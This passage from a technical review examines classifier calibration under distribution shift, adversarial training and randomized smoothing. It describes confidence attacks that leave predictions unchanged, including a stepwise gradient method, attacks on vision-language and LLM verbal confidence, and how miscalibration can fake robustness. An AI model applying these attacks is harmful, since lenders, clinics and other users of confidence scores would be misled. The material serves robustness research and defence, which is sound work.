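| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% | 5.8% |

The advantage remains after scaling, so underconfidence on clean images does not fully explain it. It seems to come mostly from a smaller loss of accuracy. Under corruption, the standard network lost 20.5 points of accuracy and the other two lost 10.6 and 10.2. For all three, the ECE after scaling is between 55% and 63% of that loss. Adversarial training roughly halved both the loss of accuracy and the calibration error, but it did not make confidence adjust any better to a given loss of accuracy.

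The results on ImageNet-100-C, made from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, fit this reading. Adversarial training barely changed accuracy on the corrupted images, from 47.5% for the standard network to 47.7% for the ℓ∞ network and 48.4% for the ℓ2 network. The ℓ∞ network was worse calibrated than the standard one, with an ECE of 12.4% compared with 10.0%, while the ℓ2 network was slightly better calibrated, at 9.4%.

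The networks in the table were also trained against much weaker attacks than usual. Kireev and colleagues set the ℓ∞ limit to 1/255 because it gave the best accuracy on the corrupted images themselves. Someone facing an unknown shift cannot choose the limit this way. At the common limit of 8/255, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below that of standard training. The ECE still tended to fall as the limit grew. Kireev and colleagues had expected this, because a classifier that gives every class the same score has a perfect ECE, like the coin toss described earlier.

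All of these measurements use artificial corruptions, so they don't show whether adversarial training helps or harms calibration when a clinic changes its scanner. The AugMix results are a reason not to assume either answer.

### Ranking errors is a different task

A hospital that sends the tenth of cases its classifier is least certain about to a doctor needs scores that rank wrong answers below right ones (a high AUC), but the scores need not be calibrated. In the fog example, the AUC falls from 0.75 in clear weather to 0.60 in fog, whether the temperature T is 1 or 3.5. Refitting T on labelled foggy images would largely repair the calibration, but no value of T would bring the AUC back to 0.75.

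*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares the error ranking of seven adversarial training methods on clean, corrupted and attacked CIFAR images, with the same architectures and training budget for each. Its main measure, AUGRC (lower is better), is the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all stages as inputs are rejected from most to least uncertain.

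This score depends on accuracy as well as ranking. With e as the error rate, it equals

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUC)

The first term remains even when the ranking is perfect. Solving for the AUC separates the two effects. The table gives accuracy and the resulting approximate AUC for four of the methods on CIFAR-10, with basic data augmentation.

| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
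| Plain adversarial training | 85.1%, 0.87 | 76.1%, 0.85 | 51.6%, 0.98 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9%, 0.81 | 76.6%, 0.79 | 55.9%, 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0%, 0.81 | 76.7%, 0.79 | 56.2%, 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2%, 0.86 | 79.9%, 0.84 | 55.4%, 0.97 |

TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT, which penalise differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, are more accurate under attack than plain adversarial training but rank their errors worse in every column. This supports Sournac and colleagues' claim that higher robust accuracy does not reliably improve ranking. Their method, EV-AT, has the lowest AUGRC in all three conditions. Its lead over plain adversarial training comes from making fewer errors, since its ranking is no better.

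Corruption lowers these networks' accuracy by 8 or 9 points but their AUC by only about 0.02. AUC is also high under attack, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong answers there. For plain adversarial training, AUGRC rises from 2.8% on clean images to 12.3% under attack, but the errors alone would put it at 11.7% even if uncertainty ranked the answers perfectly. The attack was designed to cause wrong answers, so one that targets confidence could do more damage.

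The benchmark has no network with standard training, so it cannot show whether adversarial training improves ranking. Grabinski and colleagues compared robust networks with their standard counterparts on CIFAR-10-C at the second-highest severity. The robust networks generally separated right from wrong answers better, but they did worse on fog, brightness, contrast and saturation.

### Why a certificate does not cover fog

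An ℓ2 certificate covers only perturbations shorter than its radius, and everyday changes to an image are usually much longer. Adding 5 to every value of a CIFAR image, on a scale of 0 to 255, makes a brightness change that is hard to see but has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.09. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, no certified radius can exceed 0.95, which is too small to cover that change.

Scans from a new hospital are not altered copies of the old ones, so there is no perturbation to measure. Randomized smoothing can still certify each new scan, but the certified accuracy measured at the old hospital no longer applies.

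In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of training smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C. Noise and other fine-grained corruptions did the least harm. Fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast, which change an image over large areas, cut the average certified radius by more than half in the worst cases. A plausible reason is that Gaussian noise hides fine detail first, so a classifier trained on noisy images relies on the broad patterns that fog alters.

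These results do not show what happens to calibration. At a fixed σ, a smaller radius means a lower vote share, so a smoothed classifier's confidence may well fall in fog, as it should. But the average certified radius counts wrong answers as zero, so some or all of the drop could come from extra mistakes. Finding out whether confidence falls as far as accuracy requires measuring the ECE directly, and studies of smoothed classifiers under shift mostly report only accuracy and radii.

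Some certificates cover changes of this kind, but only if the change is described in advance. *GSmooth* (2022) adds noise to the parameters of a transformation, such as the strength of a blur, and certifies a range of those parameters. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) learns a set of possible corruptions from examples and certifies against that set.

### A shift inside the smoothing pipeline

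Some smoothing pipelines create a distribution shift of their own. Denoised smoothing cleans each noisy copy before classifying it, so that an ordinary pretrained classifier can serve as the base. The ℓ2 guarantee still holds, because the denoiser and the classifier together are just another base classifier. Recent versions use a diffusion model, which estimates the noise in an image and subtracts it. If σε is the noise added to an image x and σε̂ is the model's estimate, the classifier receives

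x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

After denoising, the image still contains the error in the noise estimate, multiplied by the noise level σ. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and their denoised versions and found that it grows with σ. Large certified radii require a large σ, so a classifier trained on clean photographs has to work on inputs that are less like its training data.

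Hedayatnia and colleagues adapt the classifier by training it on denoised images, choosing the added noise to maximize the classifier's loss. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 23.0% without adaptation, 42.8% with adaptation using random noise, and 46.6% with their method.

They did not measure calibration, but such a pipeline computes its confidence by averaging the classifier's scores on denoised images. A temperature fitted on clean photographs may therefore be wrong for it even when the incoming data have not changed.

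## Can an attacker ruin the confidence without changing the answer?

An attacker can move the confidence far from the accuracy without changing any predicted class. On ImageNet, such an attack raised a standard network's calibration error from under 4% to 47%. Adversarial training limits how far an attacker can move the confidence, but it produces a network that is worse calibrated before any attack. Conversely, a badly miscalibrated network can look robust because its extreme scores interfere with the attacker's search.

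### Moving the score but not the class

A confidence attack only has to move an image closer to or further from the boundary between two classes, while an ordinary attack has to push it across. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) introduced a confidence attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*.

1. Compute the direction in which small changes to the image raise the confidence.
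2. If the network's answer is right, take a step against that direction. If it is wrong, take a step along it.
3. If the step changes the predicted class, shrink it and try again.

The attack gives right answers low confidence and wrong answers high confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that grants loans to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. The attack puts future defaulters among those applicants. Accuracy over all applicants stays the same because it depends only on the predicted classes, which the attack doesn't change. A lender who monitors only accuracy would therefore notice nothing.

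The attack can also use smaller perturbations than an ordinary attack, and it partly succeeds as soon as it moves one wrong answer above one right answer in the confidence ranking. In the strongest attack on EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong. In the worst possible case, all of EfficientNet's errors would rank above its correct answers, and a user who accepted only the most confident 22% of answers would get only errors.

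### Four directions of attack

Emde and colleagues generalise this to a family of attacks with one objective:

max over γ of η · L(f(x + γ), ω), subject to ‖γ‖ ≤ ε and F(x + γ) = F(x)

Here γ is the perturbation, f gives the scores, F gives the predicted class, and L is the cross-entropy loss for a class ω. The attacker chooses ω to be either the true class or the predicted class. With η = +1 the attack lowers the score of ω, and with η = −1 it raises it. The four combinations have different effects:

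- Lowering the predicted class's score causes underconfidence.
- Raising the predicted class's score causes overconfidence.
- Lowering the true class's score makes right answers underconfident and usually makes wrong answers more confident. The attack of Galil and El-Yaniv is essentially this one.
- Raising the true class's score usually does the reverse, so it can make confidence more informative.

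The first two attacks don't require knowing the right answers. Emde and colleagues ran all four attacks with PGD against standard and adversarially trained ("robust") networks, using ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the calibration error in percent, computed with bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust |
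|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower predicted class | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise predicted class | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |
| Lower true class | 18.79 | 23.51 | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raise true class | 2.49 | 21.84 | 1.06 | 7.36 |

The largest error, 47.23%, comes from an attacker who knows the right answers. Without that knowledge, the attacker still raises the standard ImageNet network's error to about 25%.

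### How much damage is possible?

The largest ECE an attacker can cause depends on the accuracy a and the number of classes K. If the attacker raises every confidence to 1, the ECE becomes 1 − a. If the attacker lowers every confidence to 1/K, the lowest value the top class can have, the ECE becomes a − 1/K. The ECE is highest, at 1 − a/K, when the attacker raises the confidence of wrong answers to 1 and lowers the confidence of right answers to 1/K. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) prove this upper limit in *Calibration Attacks*.

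The standard ImageNet network is about 76% accurate, so the three limits are roughly 24%, 76% and 99.9%. The overconfidence attack, at 23.72%, has nearly reached its limit, which explains why increasing ε to 3/255 raised the figure only to 23.73%. The underconfidence attack, at 25.17%, is far below its limit, probably because most of the score taken from the predicted class goes to one rival. The attack then has to stop when the two classes tie at about 0.5, leaving a gap of about 26 points between accuracy and confidence.

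The standard CIFAR-10 network is probably more vulnerable than its figures suggest. At ε = 8/255, an ordinary attack can change almost every answer of such a network. The scores change continuously as the perturbation grows from zero to full size, so the top two classes must tie before the answer changes, and neither can then score above 0.5. Just before the tie, the network still predicts the original class, with a confidence of at most about 0.5. With an accuracy of about 95%, an ideal underconfidence attack could therefore produce an ECE of about 45%, but the one in the table reached only 11.87%.

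### Stability from a worse starting point

The worst attack adds 43.5 points to the standard ImageNet network's calibration error but only 4.5 points to the robust network's. On CIFAR-10, it adds 15.7 points for the standard network and 4.9 for the robust one. The robust CIFAR-10 network was fairly stable even against attacks much larger than the perturbations of at most 3/255 that Emde and colleagues used to train it.

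Before any attack, the robust CIFAR-10 network has a calibration error of 20.69%, which is higher than the 18.79% that the strongest of these attacks caused in the standard network. Unless recalibration can remove this error, someone who expects attacks to be rare would be accepting a large, permanent error to avoid an occasional one.

Some attacks improved the robust networks' calibration. Raising confidence in the predicted class cut calibration error from 9.03% to 0.91% on ImageNet and from 20.69% to 11.92% on CIFAR-10. Both networks must have been underconfident, because raising confidence could not otherwise have reduced the error this much. The attack had roughly the same effect as temperature scaling with a temperature below 1.

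Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, find the same combination of stability and low confidence. They measure the range of uncertainty values an attacker can reach by perturbing each input within a given ε, and show in theory and on RobustBench models that adversarial training narrows this range. They argue that a narrow range protects against all attacks on uncertainty without a special defence, because no attack within ε can push the uncertainty outside it.

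But a narrow range can partly result from low confidence. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the standard model's log-odds are 2x and the adversarially trained model's are x, for μ = 1 and ε = 0.5. An attacker who can move an input at x = 0.6 by up to 0.5 can set the standard model's confidence anywhere from 0.55 to 0.90, but the adversarially trained model's only from 0.52 to 0.75. Temperature scaling the adversarially trained model with T = 0.5 makes it identical to the standard model, so its range becomes just as wide.

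With two features, some of the robust model's stability remains after temperature scaling. In the earlier example, the ideal weights were 2 and 1.2, and adversarial training gave 1 and 0.2. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves both features by s changes the log-odds by s times the sum of the weights, which is 3.2s for the ideal model and 1.2s for the robust one. Temperature scaling raises the robust model's change to about 2.6s, which removes most of its apparent advantage. The change is still smaller than 3.2s because the robust model relies less on the weaker feature.

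Emde and colleagues' figures come from networks without temperature scaling, so they don't show how much of the stability would remain after scaling. A fair test would fit a temperature to each network on clean data and then attack both.

### Attacks without a white box, and defences

An attacker does not always need access to the network's internals. Galil and El-Yaniv also computed their perturbations on a group of other networks and queried the target only for its predicted class. Obadinma and colleagues adapted Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that move the confidence in the direction the attacker wants. Their attack needed few queries.

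They also tested an attack that gives each input a random target confidence between 1/K and 1. It causes less miscalibration than the worst case, but the scores look more natural and are unrelated to correctness, so the attack may be harder to detect.

Obadinma and colleagues tried a wide range of defences, including adversarial training on confidence attacks and a correction that raises low scores, but still found significant limitations. Emde and colleagues therefore propose certificates that bound the damage an attack can do, as does *CalCErt* (2026) for medical images.

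### Graphs, image-text models and stated confidence

*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends these attacks to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by transactions. The attacker adds or removes links to the target node. Keeping the answer unchanged is harder here than with slight pixel changes, because a single link can change the predicted class. In a test on 100 nodes, a direct adaptation of the image attack succeeded on 76 and lowered confidence by 0.29 on average. Dang and colleagues' method pushes the scores of all classes towards equality and avoids links that would probably change the answer. It succeeded on all 100 and lowered confidence by 0.36.

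The effect on calibration was less consistent. On PubMed, a network of medical papers, the underconfidence attack raised the ECE of a temperature-scaled model from about 5.5% to 13.5%. The overconfidence attack raised the ECE in 13 of 20 combinations of dataset and calibration method, but lowered it in six. Dang and colleagues also conclude that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both attacks. For the ECE as defined here, this holds only for underconfidence, because the highest ECE an overconfidence attack can cause is 1 − a, which falls as the accuracy a rises.

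*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on models that answer questions about images, requiring the whole text of the answer to stay identical. The attacks targeted seven confidence measures on four models and three benchmarks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. In 83 of 84 combinations, the AUC fell below 0.5, meaning that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. The median AUC for each model and benchmark was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack and at most 0.09 after it.

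This attacker knew which answers were right, as in the strongest attacks on image classifiers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested a more realistic attacker, who assumes that confident answers are right and unconfident ones wrong. For the two confidence measures they could test this way, the AUC still fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. An attacker can therefore make the ranking worse than chance without knowing the right answers, although knowing them makes the attack much stronger.

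Among classifiers trained to estimate confidence from the models' internal activations, those that resisted the attack better were also less informative about which answers were right. A separate model that checked the answers resisted the attack only as long as the attacker could not query it or compute its gradients.

An attack that does change the answer can also distort confidence. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions. Ordinary attacks made CLIP less accurate and often less uncertain, so it was overconfident in its wrong answers. A system that relies on low confidence to catch attacked images would miss many of them.

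Some language models state their confidence in text, for example "80%". In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) lowered the average stated confidence by up to 30% with typos, synonyms and added trigger words. The effect depended strongly on the model and the prompt. When Llama-3-8B had to give a confidence for each step of its reasoning, a synonym attack lowered its average confidence on one benchmark from 83.6% to 66.2%. When GPT-3.5 had to give only an answer and a confidence, its average confidence on another benchmark fell from 94.7% to 94.4%.

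These attacks could change the answer as well as the confidence. In the Llama example, they changed 22% of the originally right answers, so part of the fall in confidence may come from comparing confidence in different answers. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made things worse.

### When miscalibration looks like robustness

Extreme confidence can also protect a model from an attacker's search without making it more robust. For example, a two-class text classifier whose logits differ by m has confidence 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)), where T is the temperature. An attacker tries small edits, one of which reduces m from 6 to 5, and keeps those that lower the confidence.

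| Temperature | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9975 | 0.9933 |
| 0.1 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5015 | 0.5013 |

At T = 0.1, the two scores differ by about 10⁻²², and a computer using ordinary precision stores both as exactly 1, so the attacker cannot tell that the edit helped. Attacks that use gradients have the same problem, because the slope of the confidence p with respect to m is p(1 − p)/T, which is close to zero when p is almost 1 or T is very large. But temperature does not change the predicted class, so any edit that makes m negative still changes the answer, although such edits are harder to find.

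Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on a film-review classifier in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They changed only the temperature, then ran DeepWordBug, an attack that makes small spelling changes. They also tested DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that produces extreme overconfidence as a side effect.

| Model | Mean confidence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | After temperature fitting | After temperature search |
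|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 97.1% | 89.0% | 20.1% | – | – |
| Overconfident | 99.98% | 89.0% | 65.6% | 21.6% | 21.1% |
| Underconfident | 50.00% | 89.0% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 87.9% | 66.7% | 22.9% | 22.3% |

In the last two columns, the attacker rescales the logits of a copy of the model, searches for harmful edits on that copy, and then uses them on the original. For the overconfident models, ordinary temperature scaling on labelled examples removes nearly all of the apparent robustness. For the underconfident model, Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature that made the attack most successful. They attribute the difference to the fitting procedure, which has more trouble finding a suitable temperature between 0 and 1 than one above 1.

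DDi-AT shows that researchers can create this illusion by accident. Raina and colleagues traced its overconfidence to a step that normalises the gradients during training. When they added the same step to a PGD-based training method, its accuracy under attack rose from 26.1% to 67.0% but fell to 25.7% after recalibration. They recommend temperature scaling in every robustness test.

The underconfident networks on RobustBench may still be robust, because RobustBench tests them with AutoAttack. This set of attacks includes one whose loss does not change when all logits are multiplied by the same positive number.

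Training at a high temperature forces the network to push its logits further apart and can bring a real gain in robustness. Raina and colleagues found that training at T = 200 raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 21.1% to 35.2%, measured after recalibration. For image classifiers, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) also reports that high training temperatures greatly improve robustness to gradient-based attacks. Networks trained this way can be extremely overconfident at T = 1, so a gain is convincing only if it remains after recalibration.

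Some defences distort confidence on purpose. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies all logits by a new random number at each query, which leaves the answer unchanged but misleads attackers who compare scores. With three or more classes, an attacker who receives all the scores could in principle get around this. The difference between the logarithms of two scores equals the difference between their logits times the random number, so dividing one such difference by another cancels that number. Honest users also receive the distorted scores, so the same input can get a different confidence each time they submit it.

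## Are randomly smoothed classifiers well calibrated when nobody attacks?

Randomized smoothing does not guarantee that a classifier's confidence on ordinary inputs matches its accuracy, yet certificates against confidence attacks start from that confidence. The same smoothed classifier can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on the noise level σ and whether users read the vote share or the averaged confidence. Few direct measurements exist for images, but some of the most heavily smoothed networks are demonstrably miscalibrated. A correction fitted after smoothing can remove much of the calibration error without changing any prediction or certified radius.

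### The same radius with different confidence

In the earlier example, the two classes follow bell curves centred on +1 and −1, each with a variance of 1. Here the base classifier predicts the sign of x, which is the most accurate rule possible. At x = 1, the true probability of class +1 is 0.88.

A noisy copy of x is x + σZ, where Z follows the standard normal distribution. The copy votes for class +1 if it is positive, so for positive x

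vote share = Φ(x/σ)

R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(x/σ)) = x

With unlimited copies, the certified radius is the distance from x to the boundary at 0, whatever σ is. But the vote share falls as σ grows, because more of the copies land across the boundary.

The averaged confidence also needs a base model that gives scores. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier at the same σ they used for smoothing and found lower certified accuracy when the two differed. In the example, the noise widens both bell curves to a variance of 1 + σ², so the best model for noisy inputs has log-odds of 2x/(1 + σ²). The table gives the average of this model's scores around x = 1, and the ECE of both measures over all inputs.

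| σ | Radius at x = 1 | Vote share at x = 1 | Averaged confidence at x = 1 | ECE, vote share | ECE, averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.99997 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The vote share is badly overconfident at σ = 0.25 and badly underconfident at σ = 2, compared with the true probability of 0.88. It is almost perfectly calibrated near σ = 0.85, but the best σ depends on the data. It would be about 0.43 if the classes were at ±2.

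The averaged confidence is too low in every row and moves towards 0.5 as σ grows, for two reasons. First, the base model's scores are correct for noisy copies, which are harder to classify than x itself. At σ = 1, its score at x = 1 is 0.73, while the correct score is 0.88. Second, averaging over the copies lowers the score further, to 0.70. Even without noise training, averaging at σ = 1 would lower a correct base score of 0.88 at x = 1 to 0.78.

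At σ = 0.25, averaging the scores of the noisy copies gives a confidence much closer to the truth than the vote share does, but at σ = 1 the vote share is closer. This complicates the case for averaging in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. The paper gives the example of an input where 95% of the copies vote for the same class but each with a very low score, and concludes that one should have very low confidence in the answer. At σ = 1, however, the low scores come from the noise and not from real doubt about the input.

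An average of well calibrated probability forecasts may be poorly calibrated, and may become more underconfident as the forecasts disagree more, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work on combining forecasts. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, explains why. Averaging generally makes the answers more accurate, but the top score of the average can never exceed the average of the members' top scores. A smoothed classifier is like an ensemble in which every member is the same network applied to a different noisy copy of the input. But heavy noise also reduces accuracy, so these forecasting results alone cannot show whether a real smoothed image classifier will be underconfident.

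### What measurements on images show

Emde and colleagues remark that only a few papers discuss the confidence of certified models. *SmoothMix* (2021), for instance, reduces overconfidence during training, but does so to enlarge the certified radius.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of calibration without an attack is Emde and colleagues' evaluation of 22 adversarially trained, smoothed CIFAR-10 networks. The smallest radius in their tables is 0.05, so the figures below are worst cases under a very small attack. These figures use the averaged confidence and include only inputs with a certified radius of at least 0.05.

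| σ | Networks | Right and certified | Worst-case ECE | Worst-case Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 5 | 78–84% | 11–17% | 0.09–0.13 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 70–77% | 15–18% | 0.12–0.17 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 48–66% | 16–22% | 0.15–0.26 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 43–46% | 23–26% | 0.28 |

The ECE column gives little evidence about clean calibration, because even a tiny attack can raise the ECE a lot by moving right answers into one bin and wrong answers into the next. The Brier score has no bins, so a tiny attack cannot raise it sharply in this way.

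At σ = 1, a perturbation of length 0.05 can move the averaged confidence by at most 0.02, and the allowance for sampling error adds less than 0.01. Even after subtracting both, two of the three networks have a Brier score above 0.25 on clean images. The refinement part of a Brier score cannot exceed 0.25, so these two networks must be miscalibrated when nobody attacks, although we cannot tell from the score whether they are overconfident or underconfident.

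The rows also differ in the strength of the attack used in training. At σ = 0.5, the Brier score ranges from 0.15 for the network trained against the weakest attack to about 0.26 for those trained against the strongest. But Emde and colleagues also tested the networks of Cohen and colleagues, which were trained with noise alone, at radii starting from zero. At small radii, less noise again gave a better Brier score on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some of this advantage comes from higher accuracy rather than better calibration. For four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the worst-case ECE at radius 0.05 stayed between 13% and 16% from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1, so it does not always rise steadily with σ.

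*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) links larger σ to votes that are spread more evenly over the classes, as the bell curves would suggest. But noise can also push nearly all inputs into one class. When Mohapatra and colleagues used σ = 0.5 to smooth a CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained on noise, at least eight of the ten classes had zero accuracy and one had 98%, so overall accuracy was below 20%. Every certified answer has a vote share above one half, so the vote shares must have been far higher than the accuracy unless the classifier abstained on most images.

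Training with noise reduces this imbalance but does not remove it. Accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1. The misclassified cats receive other labels, which makes predictions of those labels less reliable. An ECE computed over all classes can hide this because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin, as *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) points out.

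There is even less evidence on denoised smoothing. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) uses the smoothed confidences to improve an ordinary classifier's predictions on corrupted images, but evaluates the result by accuracy.

### Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Lipschitz-constrained networks provide a certified radius without any noise. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d moves its vector of logits by at most L·d. If the top logit leads the next by m, no perturbation shorter than

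R = m / (√2 · L)

can change the answer. The √2 appears because the difference between two logits can change by up to √2 times the distance that the whole vector moves.

Clean calibration is much better documented for these networks. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with different limits. In the table, a negative signed error means underconfidence, and the last column gives the certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

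| L | Accuracy | ECE | Signed error | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | −23.0% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | −13.5% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 3.2% | −3.2% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | +1.5% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 5.5% | +5.5% | 0.8% |

A tight limit stops the logits from changing quickly between neighbouring images of different classes, so the network cannot be confident even where it should be, whereas a loose limit allows the usual overconfidence.

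The best calibrated network in the table, with L = 32, has only half the certified accuracy of the network with L = 4. Temperature scaling can improve calibration without that loss, because it divides both m and L by T and so leaves R the same, as Chiron and colleagues note. One can train with L = 4 for its radii and then raise the confidence with a T below 1. This should work well, because the signed error is as large as the ECE, which means that the network is underconfident in nearly every bin. The networks in the table have not been recalibrated, so the comparison overstates how much a small L harms calibration.

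Scaling the logits after training differs from training with a larger L. The best correction for the network with L = 1 was to multiply its logits by about 1.85, far less than 32. A network trained with L = 32 learns different features and is far more accurate than the one trained with L = 1.

### Correcting the finished score

Confidence and radius can be separated in the same way for randomized smoothing. The votes determine the answer and the radius, and the operator can report g(s) instead of the confidence s, where g is any increasing function. Certified accuracy stays the same because neither the answer nor the radius depends on g. Because g is increasing, the inputs also keep the same order of confidence.

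In the example, the ideal function is known. The true probability at a distance R from the boundary is 1/(1 + e^(−2R)), and a vote share v corresponds to R = σΦ⁻¹(v), so

g(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2σΦ⁻¹(v)))

This turns the vote shares 0.99997, 0.84 and 0.69 all into 0.88 and makes the classifier perfectly calibrated at all three noise levels. Temperature scaling of the vote share comes close at σ = 2, where T = 0.4 is about right for most inputs. It does worse at σ = 0.25, where the right T is 5.2 at x = 1 but 3.8 at x = 0.5. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) describes a remedy for ensembles that sorts inputs into regions by the ensemble's prediction and fits a temperature for each region.

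The correction has to come after the averaging. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that applying a temperature to an ensemble's members before averaging can change the predicted class, while applying one afterwards cannot. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) calls calibrating after averaging "pool-then-calibrate". *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) also applies temperature scaling after combining labels from many human annotators, because this leaves the decisions unchanged.

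The other order, applying the temperature before averaging, can change which class wins. In an earlier example, class A scored 0.51 on 60 noisy copies and 0.01 on the other 40, so class B had the higher average. With a base temperature of 0.01, A's scores become 0.98 and practically zero, its average rises from 0.31 to 0.59, and A wins. The base temperature never changes a vote, so this problem doesn't arise when votes decide the answer, as in the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. But some certificates use averaged scores instead. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) change how the base model turns logits into scores because this affects the radius.

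Adjusting the base temperature may also not be enough to correct the confidence. At σ = 2 and x = 1, lowering the temperature can raise the averaged confidence no higher than the vote share of 0.69, while the true probability is 0.88.

Even the right correction cannot improve the AUC. It also treats all classes alike, so it cannot fix a classifier that is overconfident about ships and underconfident about cats.

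### How much data the correction needs

Fitting g requires labelled inputs that the network did not train on, and each must be smoothed. This takes little computation compared with certification, because it can use far fewer copies per input. The random error of a vote share based on n copies has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.016 for 1,000 copies. Smoothing 1,000 labelled inputs with 1,000 copies each takes a million runs of the network, as many as certifying ten inputs with 100,000 copies each.

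The number of labels matters more. To bound the sampling error in a bin's accuracy, *CalCErt* uses Hoeffding's inequality, which for m inputs and 95% certainty gives

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2m))

The bound is 0.14 for 100 inputs and 0.04 for 1,000. Emde and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images. If these were spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin would hold about 33 images and the bound would be 0.24. A correction that estimates each bin separately therefore needs thousands of labelled inputs.

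Fitting a single temperature takes far fewer inputs. In the bell-curve example, fitting one scale factor to 1,000 inputs gives a confidence at x = 1 that is typically within 1.3 percentage points of the correct 0.88. With 100 inputs, the typical error is about 4 percentage points.

The limited number of copies also affects the correction in other ways. At σ = 0.25, about half of the inputs in the example would get all 100,000 votes for one class. Their vote share is exactly 1, but only 96% of these answers are right. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 1 unchanged, while a correction based on bins can lower it to 0.96. Neither method can recover differences in difficulty among these inputs, because they all have the same score.

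The certified radius is also too small. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) examines a point at distance 1 from a straight boundary and finds that the shortfall is largest when σ is small. With the expected vote counts out of 100,000, the certified radius is about 0.91 at σ = 0.25, 0.99 at σ = 1 and 0.97 at σ = 2, instead of 1.

The lower bound on the vote share used for certification is a poor measure of confidence because it is designed to underestimate that share. For 90 votes out of 100, it is below 0.8. The plain vote fraction is a better starting point, and recalibration should be fitted using as many noisy copies per input as the deployed system will use.

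Finally, the temperature fit should cover the same kind of inputs that the deployed classifier answers, which depend on its rule for abstaining. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes two procedures. One only predicts and needs less computation. It compares the two leading classes and answers if a fair coin would be unlikely to produce such a lead. The other certifies, which usually requires the top class to have more than half of all votes. If class A has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the first procedure answers and the second abstains. Fitting the temperature or measuring ECE only on certified inputs leaves out such cases.

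## How can calibration under attack be bounded?

Randomized smoothing guarantees a range for each prediction's confidence, and a short formula turns those ranges into a worst-case Brier score. Finding the worst-case ECE requires a search over bins. The search Emde and colleagues use can miss the maximum, but an exact calculation is feasible with 15 bins. For networks without smoothing, *CalCErt* offers a bound for each bin, but its derivation has two gaps.

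### From a fixed class to a range of confidence

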